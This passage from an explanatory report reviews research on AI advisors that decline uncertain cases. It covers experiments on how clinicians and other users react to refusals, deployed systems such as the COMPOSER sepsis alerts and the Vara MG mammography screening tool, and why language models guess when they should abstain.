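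The lower threshold is safer here if the advisor is right 70% of the time, but the fixed threshold is better if the storm reduces its accuracy on those 8 cases below about 53%. An advisor trained on mild weather is also most likely to be overconfident during storms, so the objection is strong when busy periods are also unfamiliar, and much weaker when the extra load is ordinary, as on a cold weekday evening. A designer can therefore let the threshold fall with the queue for familiar cases only, with a floor below which the advisor never recommends. The controller should also be able to see that the threshold has changed.

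Both queue-based methods have another weakness. The system learns whether it was right only when a person reviews the case. If it becomes too confident about one kind of case, it stops declining those cases and gets no reviews that could correct it. Lykouris and Weng built an example in which 95% of videos were harmful, but text posts always had the longer queue. A standard learning method almost certainly never had a video reviewed, so it kept them all. Their remedy reserves one priority place in the queue for a post whose type the system still can't classify.

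Saketos and colleagues deal with this by using a cautious estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come in. They tested the method with small language models, measuring confidence by how many of 20 answers agreed. On medical exam questions, agreement was a poor guide to accuracy, and one model was right only 79% of the time even when all its answers agreed. A policy that trusted agreement as a measure of accuracy had 20 to 65 times the excess loss of their best learning method. On maths questions, where agreement was a better guide, that policy was competitive with the basic version of their method.

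Each operator's threshold can be set from the expected loss from that person's errors. The controller in the earlier calculations, who is right 85% of the time, has a threshold of 83%. For a controller who is right 95% of the time, declining has an expected loss of 0.7 and the threshold is 93%. With the grid advisor's daily cases, the first controller would get 200 refusals and the second 500. The second controller would therefore do more of the hard work, and may tire until they are no longer the more accurate of the two. (The next section covers experiments on the mental burden of refusals.) Calculating the queue price separately for each person can correct this, because a skilled controller with a long queue would then get fewer refusals.

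Uneven assignment also distorts how managers judge analysts. Alves and colleagues warn that an analyst who gets the hardest cases will appear to make more mistakes than those who get easy ones. They suggest occasionally giving everyone some randomly selected cases and judging performance on those, which would also provide fresh data for estimating each person's accuracy.

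## What do people do when the advisor declines?

The thresholds in the earlier examples assume that the controller, who is right 85% of the time when working alone, is just as accurate after the advisor declines. They also assume that refusals don't change how the controller treats recommendations on other cases. Experiments have cast doubt on both assumptions, although some of the effects they found were helpful.

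### Telling people that the advisor declined

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. About 70% of the cameras' images contain no animal. A model sorted the images and deferred about 1% of them to people.

In the experiment, 198 online participants each looked for animals in 80 deferred images, 20 with each of four messages. The researchers chose images so that the model was right on exactly half of them.

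| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% |
| Notice that the model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
| Both the notice and the prediction | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from averages in the paper.)

The deferral notice raised accuracy compared with no message, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants took the notice as a sign that the image was difficult and concentrated harder, but the paper includes no timings that could confirm this. Seeing no message is also not quite the same as having no advisor, because those images were mixed in with the others and participants knew that an AI system was involved.

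Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy because wrong predictions misled people more than right ones helped them. Compared with no message, a wrong prediction reduced accuracy by 8.7 percentage points and a right one raised it by 5.1. Right predictions could change fewer answers because, even without seeing a prediction, participants agreed with the model on about 70% of the images it got right, but on only 45% of those it got wrong.

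If these effects stayed the same, showing predictions would help once the model was right on more than 63% of the images, since 0.63 × 5.1 roughly equals 0.37 × 8.7. The model's accuracy on all the images it deferred was 57.7%, so withholding its predictions was better, but only by about 0.7 points. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would carry over to other tasks or to experts. Two specialists who took the same test also did better with the deferral notice, but the other effects differed slightly.

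### Clinicians and missed treatments

People often follow an automated system's advice even when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. Withholding doubtful advice should prevent these errors, as long as the refusals don't cause new ones. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states.

Each clinician assessed nine patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease called COPD. A patient can have any combination of them. Clinicians rated how likely each cause was and then chose treatments. They assessed the first three patients without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of a model's predictions, while 134 saw some of them replaced with the message "the model defers to you".

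The researchers picked 28 of the model's 135 predictions to withhold by hand, rather than with a real selector. Only about 10% of those 28 were right, so the precision of the refusals was about 90%, compared with 30% for the grid advisor at a threshold of 80%. The experiment measures how clinicians respond to nearly ideal refusals, not whether a real system could choose what to withhold this accurately.

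The results for those 28 predictions were:

| | Clinician alone | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decision | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Diagnosed a condition that was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed a condition that was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Gave an unnecessary treatment | 38% | 53% | 40% |

Jabbour and colleagues compared both AI groups with clinicians working alone. The mostly wrong predictions significantly lowered diagnostic and treatment accuracy, and significantly increased false diagnoses and unnecessary treatments. When the model declined, missed treatments rose significantly, by 35% in relative terms. Missed diagnoses also rose, from 39% to 46%, but neither that increase nor the differences in overall accuracy were significant.

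Despite those non-significant results, clinicians may have decided differently than they would have alone. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a 10-point fall in diagnostic accuracy, so the study could easily miss a smaller one. Treatment accuracy also regained only 5 of the 11 points it had lost.

Even so, selective advice gave the best overall accuracy. Both groups saw the model's other 107 predictions, which were 91% accurate and raised diagnostic accuracy on those cases from 80% to about 85%. Weighting the two sets of predictions by size gives a rough overall accuracy of 77% for clinicians alone, 79% with every prediction shown and 81% with selective advice.

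That ranking can change if some errors are worse than others. Suppose a missed condition has a penalty of 20 and a false diagnosis a penalty of 4, as in the earlier power-line example, and that half of the conditions are present. Using the diagnostic rates in the table, the expected loss on the 28 predictions is 4.44 for clinicians alone, 5.26 with the predictions shown and 5.02 with them withheld. Accuracy has almost recovered, but about 70% of the extra loss remains. (This depends on the rise in missed diagnoses being real.)

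Less experienced staff may be more exposed to bad advice. Seeing the mostly wrong predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 21 points among physician assistants and nurse practitioners and by 6 among physicians. Withholding the predictions recovered 15 points for the physician assistants and nurse practitioners and 4 for the physicians. The study was too small to test these subgroups for significance.

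### Why clinicians missed more

Jabbour and colleagues suggest three reasons why clinicians might miss more diagnoses after an AI refusal. Clinicians may take the refusal to mean that the condition is absent. Conditions with a visible prediction may come to mind more easily than the one without a prediction, an effect called availability bias. Or the refusal may make the case seem harder and prompt slow, analytical thinking, which some research links to more diagnostic errors.

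The results offer little evidence that analytical thinking was to blame. Clinicians rated cases as harder after a refusal, but only by 0.1 points on a four-point scale. False diagnoses fell from 27% to 21%, which suggests that clinicians were not simply making more mistakes.

Availability bias and misreading the refusal both fit the pattern better, since either would make clinicians less willing to diagnose the condition the model left out. Clinicians could continue the survey only after confirming that a refusal meant the model "may or may not" believe the condition was present. This counts against misreading, but someone can pass the check and still forget what a refusal means a few patients later. An experiment could separate the two explanations by withholding all three predictions for some patients. Availability bias should then disappear, because no visible predictions would favour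 other conditions, but misreading would still cause missed diagnoses.

Fatigue may also explain some of the extra misses. Clinicians always worked alone on the first three patients and with AI on the next six, and no group worked without AI throughout.

If an advisor in a control room recommends action on two overloaded lines but declines to recommend anything for a third, the controller might overlook the third line or assume it is safe. A sensible precaution is to list that line alongside the others, with a message that the advisor has not assessed the danger.

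### Effects on later advice

Refusals can also change how people treat the advice they do receive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked 455 online participants to make eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants picked an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. Each decision had two good options, and the rest were clearly worse.

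One group saw the message "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions in the middle of the session, while the other group always got advice. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended a good option that the participant hadn't chosen, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it. Since the refusals were random and the advice was always sound, any difference between the groups must come from how people reacted to the refusals, not from better advice.

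Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial expertise highest, the share accepting the advice was 53.3% with refusals and 38.2% without. Among the other 340, it was 68.1% with refusals and 73.4% without. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant, but the drop among the less confident participants was not significant by itself.

Refusals seem to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest in the advice. The evidence is clearest for decisions where their first answer was wrong. Before the first refusal, or the equivalent point in the group that always received advice, the two groups accepted advice at similar rates (61% and 57%). Afterwards, those who had experienced refusals accepted it 67% of the time, compared with 41% for those who always received it.

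If those figures held more widely, an advisor could decline at random in up to 38% of the cases where a confident expert was wrong and still correct as many mistakes as one that never declined (62% × 67% is about 41%). Random refusals would not have this benefit for the less confident participants. But the figures for experts come from only 182 decisions in sessions of about 15 minutes, so they are a weak basis for setting a threshold.

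Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to cognitive burden, the mental effort of weighing each recommendation against one's own judgment. The self-rated experts rated this burden at 2.14 on a five-point scale with refusals and 2.64 without them. The other participants rated it at 2.81 either way. However, their analysis links only 2.3 percentage points of the experts' higher acceptance to the lower burden, out of a raw difference of about 15.

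The paper also finds almost no remaining effect after accounting for burden. But that estimate combines the self-rated experts with the other participants, whose acceptance moved in the opposite direction, so the two effects could cancel out. Burden therefore looks like a small part of the explanation. Participants rated burden only after making all their decisions, so it is hard to know whether lower burden led to higher acceptance or the reverse.

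The researchers found no sign that refusals made the remaining advice seem more trustworthy or made the experts doubt themselves. Participants' opinion of their own expertise predicted how they responded to refusals, but their actual accuracy did not. A manager who wants to adjust an advisor for each controller would therefore need to measure confidence as well as skill. The instructions described refusals favourably, as a policy of advising only when the AI's input would help, so people might respond worse to an unexplained refusal.

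### Gains from simulated clinicians

Some studies estimate the benefit of withholding advice without observing how anyone reacts. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) used emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. One model predicted which arriving patients would die or need intensive care, and another predicted which discharged patients would return within 30 days. A third, "auditor" model hid predictions that were likely to be wrong or uncertain.

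The clinicians' original decisions came from the records, but two rules simulated their responses to the AI. Clinicians always accepted a prediction for certain patients, such as elderly people or those with many chronic conditions, and accepted it 20% of the time for everyone else. They also changed a decision only if the model predicted more danger to the patient than they had. If the auditor hid a prediction, the original decision stood.

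The table gives the AUROC for separating patients who had a bad outcome from those who didn't. The ranges cover three versions of the auditor.

| Task | Clinician alone | All predictions shown | Some predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, Nashville | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Arrival, Boston | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

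At discharge, where clinicians were more accurate than the model, hiding predictions was better than showing them all, but it was not better elsewhere. It was the best of the three options only at discharge in Nashville, where it improved on clinicians alone by at most 0.009.

A gain that small might disappear with real clinicians. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians undertreated patients after a refusal, whereas a simulated clinician never reacts to a hidden prediction. A doctor who took the refusal as reassurance might discharge more patients who later had to return.

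Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how people interpret a missing alert. They also warn that clinicians might ignore alerts that appear only some of the time, or trust them too much after learning that the system hides doubtful ones. They propose a clinical trial comparing full advice, selective advice and no advice. Until then, their results are more useful for deciding when withholding advice might be worth testing than for estimating how much it would help.

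### Withhold the advice or add a caveat?

An advisor could also show a doubtful recommendation with a warning or a probability, such as "act, 60%". An ideal reasoner who understood that information would do no worse with it on average, because they could ignore it and decide as before. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) uses this argument to test how real people behave.

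Their participants judged whether statements were true. Let V(x) be the probability that a person judges a statement correctly after the AI says that its chance of being true is x. Suppose half of the statements have a 40% chance and half have a 60% chance. An AI that gives only the average, 50%, leads to an accuracy of V(0.5). One that gives the exact figures leads to an accuracy of

(V(0.4) + V(0.6)) / 2.

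If V is convex (curved upwards like a bowl), the second value is never lower than the first, so exact figures are at least as good as vague ones. V is always convex for an ideal reasoner whose own information is independent of the AI's, but it may not be for real people, for example if a confident figure makes them stop checking.

Agarwal and colleagues measured V with 1,501 online participants, who saw calibrated probabilities from GPT-4o, and found no significant departure from a convex curve. They then compared several ways of using the probabilities in a second experiment:

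| Who decides and what people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide every case without AI probabilities | 68.9% |
| People decide every case with exact probabilities | 72.3% |
| People decide every case with one of three rounded probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without individual probabilities | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with exact probabilities | 74.9% |

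When the AI decided the confident cases, withholding the probabilities on uncertain cases made only a slight difference to accuracy, and the difference wasn't significant.

The policy with rounded probabilities is closer to an advisor, because people make every decision. It showed them a 24%, 57% or 81% probability that a statement was true. About 65% of all the statements were true, so showing 57% told people little more than declining would have. People did as well with this policy as with exact probabilities.

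In the wildlife experiment, by contrast, people did about 3 points worse when they saw both the deferral notice and the prediction than when they saw the notice alone. The form of the caveat may explain the difference, since the wildlife message still included a definite verdict, while a figure of 57% is obviously weak evidence. The fact-checkers also saw the right answer after every statement, so they could learn how much to trust the AI, whereas a controller who reroutes power gets no such feedback.

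The case for withholding advice is that people find it hard to disregard an answer once they have seen it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films and could always say "I don't know". The AI almost always got these questions wrong. In the first experiment, participants answered "I don't know" to 36% of questions without AI and to only 6% when they could ask it for advice.

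In a later experiment without payments for accuracy, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. Paying people 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one made them consult the AI slightly less often. But even with a reminder of the payments before every question, they said "I don't know" only 8% of the time with AI, compared with 41% without it. When the AI's answers appeared automatically and no money was at stake, people said "I don't know" 1% of the time, compared with 35% without AI.

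An operator who sees a bad recommendation may therefore become less willing to admit that the case is unclear and ask for help. But the answers in these experiments weren't marked as doubtful, so the results don't show that a caveat would fail. Wolczynski and colleagues cite work by Kim and others in which first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but...", reduced over-reliance when people looked up information.

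People sometimes rely on AI too little. Agarwal and colleagues' participants did so mainly because they overrated their own information. When the AI was confident, they would have been right more often if they had simply followed it. Showing them the AI's probabilities reduced three measures of their effort by 9% to 11%, but still helped overall. The paper cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which a more precise AI reduced effort by nearly 40% and led to lower accuracy than a less precise one.

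Both approaches depend on the advisor recognising which of its answers are doubtful, so neither helps with confident errors such as the wrong transformer rating. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study saw a score from 0 to 100 with every prediction, and the bad predictions still misled them.

A designer who has checked an advisor's probabilities on held-out cases has good reason to show them if the operator has time to weigh them. Showing them is unlikely to reduce accuracy much on doubtful cases, and a controller who knows that a crew is already working on the line may find even a 60% estimate useful. If the advisor can offer only a definite verdict or an untested score, it is safer to withhold the doubtful recommendation and tell the operator so. This advice combines results from different tasks, because none of these experiments gave professionals a refusal in some cases and a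 calibrated probability in others.

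## What has happened where such advisors were put to work?

Hospitals and clinics have used at least two advisors that decline some cases, with published results for both. COMPOSER warns emergency nurses about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and Vara MG helps radiologists read mammograms. Results were better with each system than without it, but neither study tested a version that never declined, so it is hard to tell how much declining contributed.

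### How COMPOSER recognises an unfamiliar patient

Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe a neural network that assesses each patient every hour. It uses 40 variables, such as temperature, heart rate and blood tests, to predict sepsis 4 to 48 hours before doctors would suspect it. Missing tests or a different hospital's routines can make such predictions unreliable, so COMPOSER first checks whether the patient's record resembles those it learned from:

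1. The network condenses the record into a short list of numbers, giving less weight to old measurements.
2. It compares this list with two reference sets of equal size from the training hospital, one of records with sepsis and one of records without.
3. For each set, it calculates what share of the reference records are at least as unusual as the new one. (A record is unusual if its numbers point in a different direction from the others'.)
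4. If the share is 5% or less for both sets, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no risk score. A match with either set is enough to get a score.

Suppose each set has 1,000 records. If a new record is more unusual than 980 of the sepsis records and 900 of the others, its shares are 2% and 10%, so COMPOSER gives it a score. If the second share were 3%, COMPOSER would decline.

This borrows the conformal idea of ranking a new case among known ones, but it only tests whether the patient resembles those cases and doesn't guarantee that the risk score is accurate. If the reference sets were random samples, at most about 5% of new records from the same hospital should fail both tests. But in intensive care, COMPOSER declined about a quarter of the records without sepsis, even at the hospital that supplied its training data. This is probably because the designers filtered the reference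 records by how much data was missing and how large the prediction error was, so an ordinary patient with few test results can look unusual.

The designers chose those filters using a measure that penalizes missed sepsis more than false alarms. Across more than 6 million hourly records, COMPOSER declined about 20% of records without sepsis and 8% of those with it. A refusal in one hour leaves other chances to detect the illness, and in a typical group of patients, COMPOSER declined every relevant hour for only about 1% of those who developed sepsis.

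### False alarms at a second hospital

Shashikumar and colleagues trained COMPOSER on patients in San Diego and tested it on past records from Emory University Hospital. They compared it with an ordinary neural network that used the same patient data:

| False alarms per patient-hour | Ordinary network | COMPOSER | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0.296 | 0.043 | 85.5% |
| Emergency department | 0.172 | 0.038 | 77.9% |

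In an intensive care unit with 20 beds, that is a drop from about six false alarms an hour to fewer than one.

The refusals may account for only part of this reduction in false alarms. The ordinary network also lacked COMPOSER's method of discounting old measurements and its other features meant to help it work in new hospitals. COMPOSER declined about a quarter of the intensive care records without sepsis. For refusals alone to explain the reduction, that quarter would have to account for 85% of the ordinary network's false alarms. Incomplete records probably cause more than their share of false alarms, but the comparison doesn't show how many.

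The published share of intensive care alarms that proved right rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%, which is hard to reconcile with such a large reduction in false alarms. If both systems detected the same share of sepsis cases, removing 85% of the false alarms should have raised that share to about 67%. The two measures may count alarms differently.

### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

COMPOSER went live in two emergency departments in San Diego in December 2022. If a patient's risk score was above the threshold, a nurse who opened the chart saw an alert with the main reasons for the score. The system produced about 235 alerts a month, or fewer than two per nurse. Nurses responded to more than half of them by saying they would notify a doctor immediately.

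Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, studied 6,217 patients with sepsis, 5,065 before the launch of the prediction model, COMPOSER, and 1,152 in the five months after it. In the later group, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model predicted that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER (95% confidence interval 9.8% to 13.0%), a difference of about 22 deaths.

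More than half of that benefit depends on the model's prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. Mortality before the launch was actually 10.3%, and using that rate as the baseline gives about 9 lives. The adjustment may well be right, since the later period ran from December to April and sepsis patients tend to do worse in winter. But the reduction was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

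The alerts could plausibly have helped by improving early treatment. The share of patients who received all the recommended early treatment was 53.4%, compared with a predicted 48.4%, and patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses said they would notify a doctor.

A before-and-after study can't separate the effect of these alerts from the effects of everything else that changed. The hospitals had spent about six months preparing, including training nurses and adjusting the alerts during a silent trial. That attention to sepsis could have improved care by itself. Both departments started using COMPOSER, so there was no comparison group from the same months.

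Even a comparison group without COMPOSER would have shown only the effect of the whole system. To measure the effect of the refusals, a hospital would need to run the same network with the reference-set check switched off for some patients or shifts. It would also need to include people without sepsis, who account for most of the refusals and should benefit mainly from fewer false alarms and unnecessary antibiotics. Boussina and colleagues included only patients with sepsis and acknowledge that they didn't measure the effects on anyone else.

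The paper also doesn't report how often COMPOSER declined in daily use, or what nurses saw when it did. An alert requires a high score, so neither indeterminate nor low-risk patients trigger one. A nurse reassured by the absence of an alert could miss sepsis in a patient the system never assessed. In 2021, Shashikumar and colleagues had already noted that it was unclear how staff should treat indeterminate cases differently from low-risk ones. They suggested sorting indeterminate cases by cause, so that too much missing data, for example, might prompt a request for more laboratory tests.

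### Looking for more evidence instead of stopping

A later version, COMPOSER-LLM, gathers more evidence when the risk score is near the alarm threshold. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system for early sepsis prediction*, explain that scores between 0.5 and 0.75 often produced false alarms. For patients in this range, a language model searches the doctors' notes for signs such as fever, confusion or a suspected bacterial infection. A separate calculation uses these signs to rank severe sepsis against 18 conditions that resemble it. The system raises an alert if sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. Scores above 0.75 trigger an alert without these checks.

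The new step handles ambiguous patients. COMPOSER still uses the reference-set check to reject the records of unfamiliar ones.

The researchers ran both versions on 754 emergency visits in May and June 2024:

| | COMPOSER | COMPOSER-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases detected | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Alerts that proved right | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.034 | 0.0086 |

The way they counted alerts favours the new version. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if sepsis was among the top five conditions, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis ranked first. If sepsis ranked third for a patient who didn't have it, the system could raise a false alert that wasn't counted as one.

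Some of the false alarms may have been useful. Two doctors reviewed 50 of them and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. The system ran silently during the test, so the results don't show how nurses would respond to it or whether patients would benefit. It also has to wait until someone has started writing notes, which could delay an alert.

The division of labour seems important. When the researchers asked the language model directly whether a patient with an uncertain score had sepsis, the system detected 34.4% of cases in an earlier set of visits, compared with 72.1% for the version that extracts signs and ranks conditions.

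### Mammograms the AI leaves untagged

In Germany's breast cancer screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI system, Vara MG, gives advice only when its score is very low or very high and leaves the other cases to the radiologists. This approach, called decision referral, comes from a 2022 simulation by Leibig and colleagues.

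At least one radiologist used the AI viewer for 260,739 of the women, who made up the AI group:

| AI result | Share of women | What the radiologist sees | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely to show cancer | 59.4% | A "normal" tag before reading | 16 seconds |
| Uncertain | 39.1% | No tag | 30 seconds |
| Highly suspicious | 1.5% | An alert, if the radiologist finds nothing suspicious | 99 seconds |

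The highly suspicious cases also have no tag at first. The alert, called the safety net, appears only after the radiologist has judged the mammogram unsuspicious, so it can't influence the first reading. It appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 cases. Those changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

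The reading times suggest that advice can save time on some mammograms and add time on others. Radiologists took about twice as long to read an untagged mammogram as one tagged normal, and they took longest on those where the AI might contradict them. But the researchers measured times only in the AI group, and mammograms without suspicious features are probably quicker to read anyway.

The average reading times, which are longer than the medians, were 39 seconds for each mammogram tagged normal and 67 seconds for each of the others. At that pace, one radiologist would need about 14 hours to read the mammograms of 1,000 women, compared with 18.6 hours if every case took 67 seconds. The tags therefore save at most about a quarter of the reading time, and probably much less.

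### More cancers found, after a large adjustment

Radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer or their usual software, and the "normal" tag was already visible in the list of cases. Some read the cases tagged normal in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this because the AI viewer couldn't enlarge all four images at once for part of the study, and because consensus meetings were easier when everyone had used the same software.

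As a result, the control group contained more of the difficult cases. Eisemann and colleagues call this "severe selection bias" and had to change their planned analysis. They used a weighting method that gives most influence to cases with a similar chance of ending up in either group, based on which radiologists read them and whether the AI rated them normal. The adjustment changed the results considerably:

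| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, radiologists in the AI group detected 17.6% more cancers, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.7% to 30.8%. The recall rate was slightly lower, but the difference could be due to chance. Without the adjustment, the AI group would appear to have detected a few more cancers and made many more recalls.

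The adjustment looks reasonable, and the result held up under several other methods. The researchers also tested whether their method would find an effect where there was none. It found a difference of 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a sizeable bias could remain. For example, radiologists may have moved the most worrying untagged cases to their usual software, which would put extra cancers in the control group and make the AI look less useful than it was. A trial that assigned the viewer at random would avoid this problem.

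Finding more cancers also does not necessarily prevent more deaths. The one extra cancer found per 1,000 women included about 0.6 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow the women for two to three years to see whether fewer cancers appear between screening rounds.

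Vara, which makes the system, employs some of the paper's authors and monitored the AI's predictions during the study. It also updated the software ten times and the AI models three times, though never with data from the study. Because the maker supervised its product this closely, the results may not hold at a clinic with less support. The researchers registered the protocol and published the anonymised data and analysis code, which reduces the concern about bias.

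### When the "normal" tag is wrong

A confident mistake is more dangerous than a refusal because it can make a radiologist less careful. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 women whose mammograms the AI had tagged normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, they found 25 among the 107,164 women whose mammograms the AI had also rated normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36.

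The tag may have led radiologists to overlook some of the missing 16. But the evidence is weak, because a gap this size is close to what chance could produce and radiologists chose which cases to read in which viewer. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled slightly more of the women with a normal tag (12 per 1,000, compared with 11), which doesn't suggest they simply stopped looking. Neither count includes cancers that the AI and both radiologists missed.

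Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would happen if nobody read the mammograms tagged normal. Readings would fall by 56.7%, recalls would be 15% lower than in the control group, and cancer detection would still be 16.7% higher. But the 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the tag would go undetected at screening. The software would also stop being an advisor, because it would make the final decision for more than half of the women.

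Like the COMPOSER studies, PRAIM can't show whether declining was better than always giving advice. Testing that would require showing some radiologists a verdict or a probability for the 39% of cases that Vara MG left untagged. The safety-net alerts, which are recommendations rather than refusals, could alone explain much of the improvement.

### Data centres and aircraft

Figures from working systems are scarcer outside medicine. The power-grid and fraud-review studies described earlier were simulations. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a real industrial system, which Google introduced in 2016 to recommend ways to cool its data centres with less energy. Operators learned from the recommendations but found that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. Google then let the system control the cooling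 directly, though operators could take back control at any time.

Every five minutes, the system evaluates possible settings and discards those it has low confidence in. It then chooses the most efficient of the remaining settings that meet its safety limits, and a local control system checks the choice again. If the AI breaks a safety limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state. Energy efficiency was about 12% better than the historical level at launch and about 30% better nine months later.

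Gamble and Gao don't report how many settings the system discarded or how many of those would have caused trouble, so the energy savings don't show whether it discarded the right ones. Discarding a setting also differs from declining a case, because the system can usually choose another setting without giving the operator extra work. The more relevant finding for an advisor is that good recommendations can take so much work to follow that operators would rather hand over control.

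In aviation, regulators are still developing the rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 that places an advisor in Level 1, where the AI assists but a person makes every decision and carries out every action. For now, EASA won't accept machine learning in the most safety-critical functions. The guidance includes worked examples, such as a visual landing system from Daedalean, to test whether developers can meet the objectives. These examples aren't records of systems in service.

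A central idea in this guidance is the operating domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. A developer might limit a landing camera to certain altitudes, daylight and fog-free weather. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, describe two checks that certification guidance calls for during flight. One checks whether conditions stay within the stated limits, and the other checks whether they match the data the system learned from.

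The first check is simple and doesn't depend on the AI's confidence, so it would work even if the AI were 99% confident in thick fog. But it can only detect conditions that someone thought to list. Only the second check could catch an unusual runway marking on a clear day, and that check has all the weaknesses of the detectors described earlier.

These requirements are not yet settled law. According to a conference paper by EASA (2026), the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its next guidance document, which covers more independent systems, and invited comments until August.

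The conference paper suggests questions for aviation authorities to ask developers, such as how they will detect declining performance or changes in the data after a system enters service. The refusal rate would be useful to request. Shashikumar and colleagues proposed tracking COMPOSER's weekly or monthly rate of indeterminate cases and using it to trigger a planned update, such as retraining the model on data from the hospital's own patients.

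## Do today's language models decline when they should?

COMPOSER and Vara MG decline because their designers gave them an explicit rule for doing so. A general-purpose language model usually has no such rule, so whether it declines to answer when it lacks the information depends largely on its training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the 2025 paper that proposed the exam scoring described earlier, gives an example. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

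### Why training leads to guessing

Developers first train a language model to imitate a huge collection of text (pretraining), then adjust it to give useful answers (post-training). Kalai and his colleagues argue that pretraining produces some false statements even if the text contains none, and that the usual way of testing models then rewards guessing.

The argument about pretraining uses the model to classify statements as true or false. Let V be the number of plausible true statements and E the much larger number of plausible false ones. The model "accepts" a statement if its probability of writing that statement is above 1/E. Half the statements in the test set are true, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are false, picked at random.

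- If the model accepts 10% of the false statements, it writes those statements more than 10% of the time, because each has a probability above 1/E.
- If it rejects 10% of the true statements, a calibrated model also writes rejected statements about 10% of the time. True statements can account for at most V/E of that, so the rest are false.

Adding the two parts gives

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test set judged wrongly) − V/E − δ,

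where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. In this example the model misjudges 10% of the test set, so at least about 20% of what it writes is false. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit the text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

Birthdays are a hard case because no pattern connects a person to a date. For facts like these, the paper proves that the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. This share is Alan Turing's standard estimate of how often the next fact will be one that the sample didn't contain. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version that left out prompts and "I don't know" answers.

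Other errors come from the model's limitations. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word and counted one D.

Even so, a finished product need not give false answers. A system with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors, but it would imitate the training text poorly. Post-training could move a model toward this behavior.

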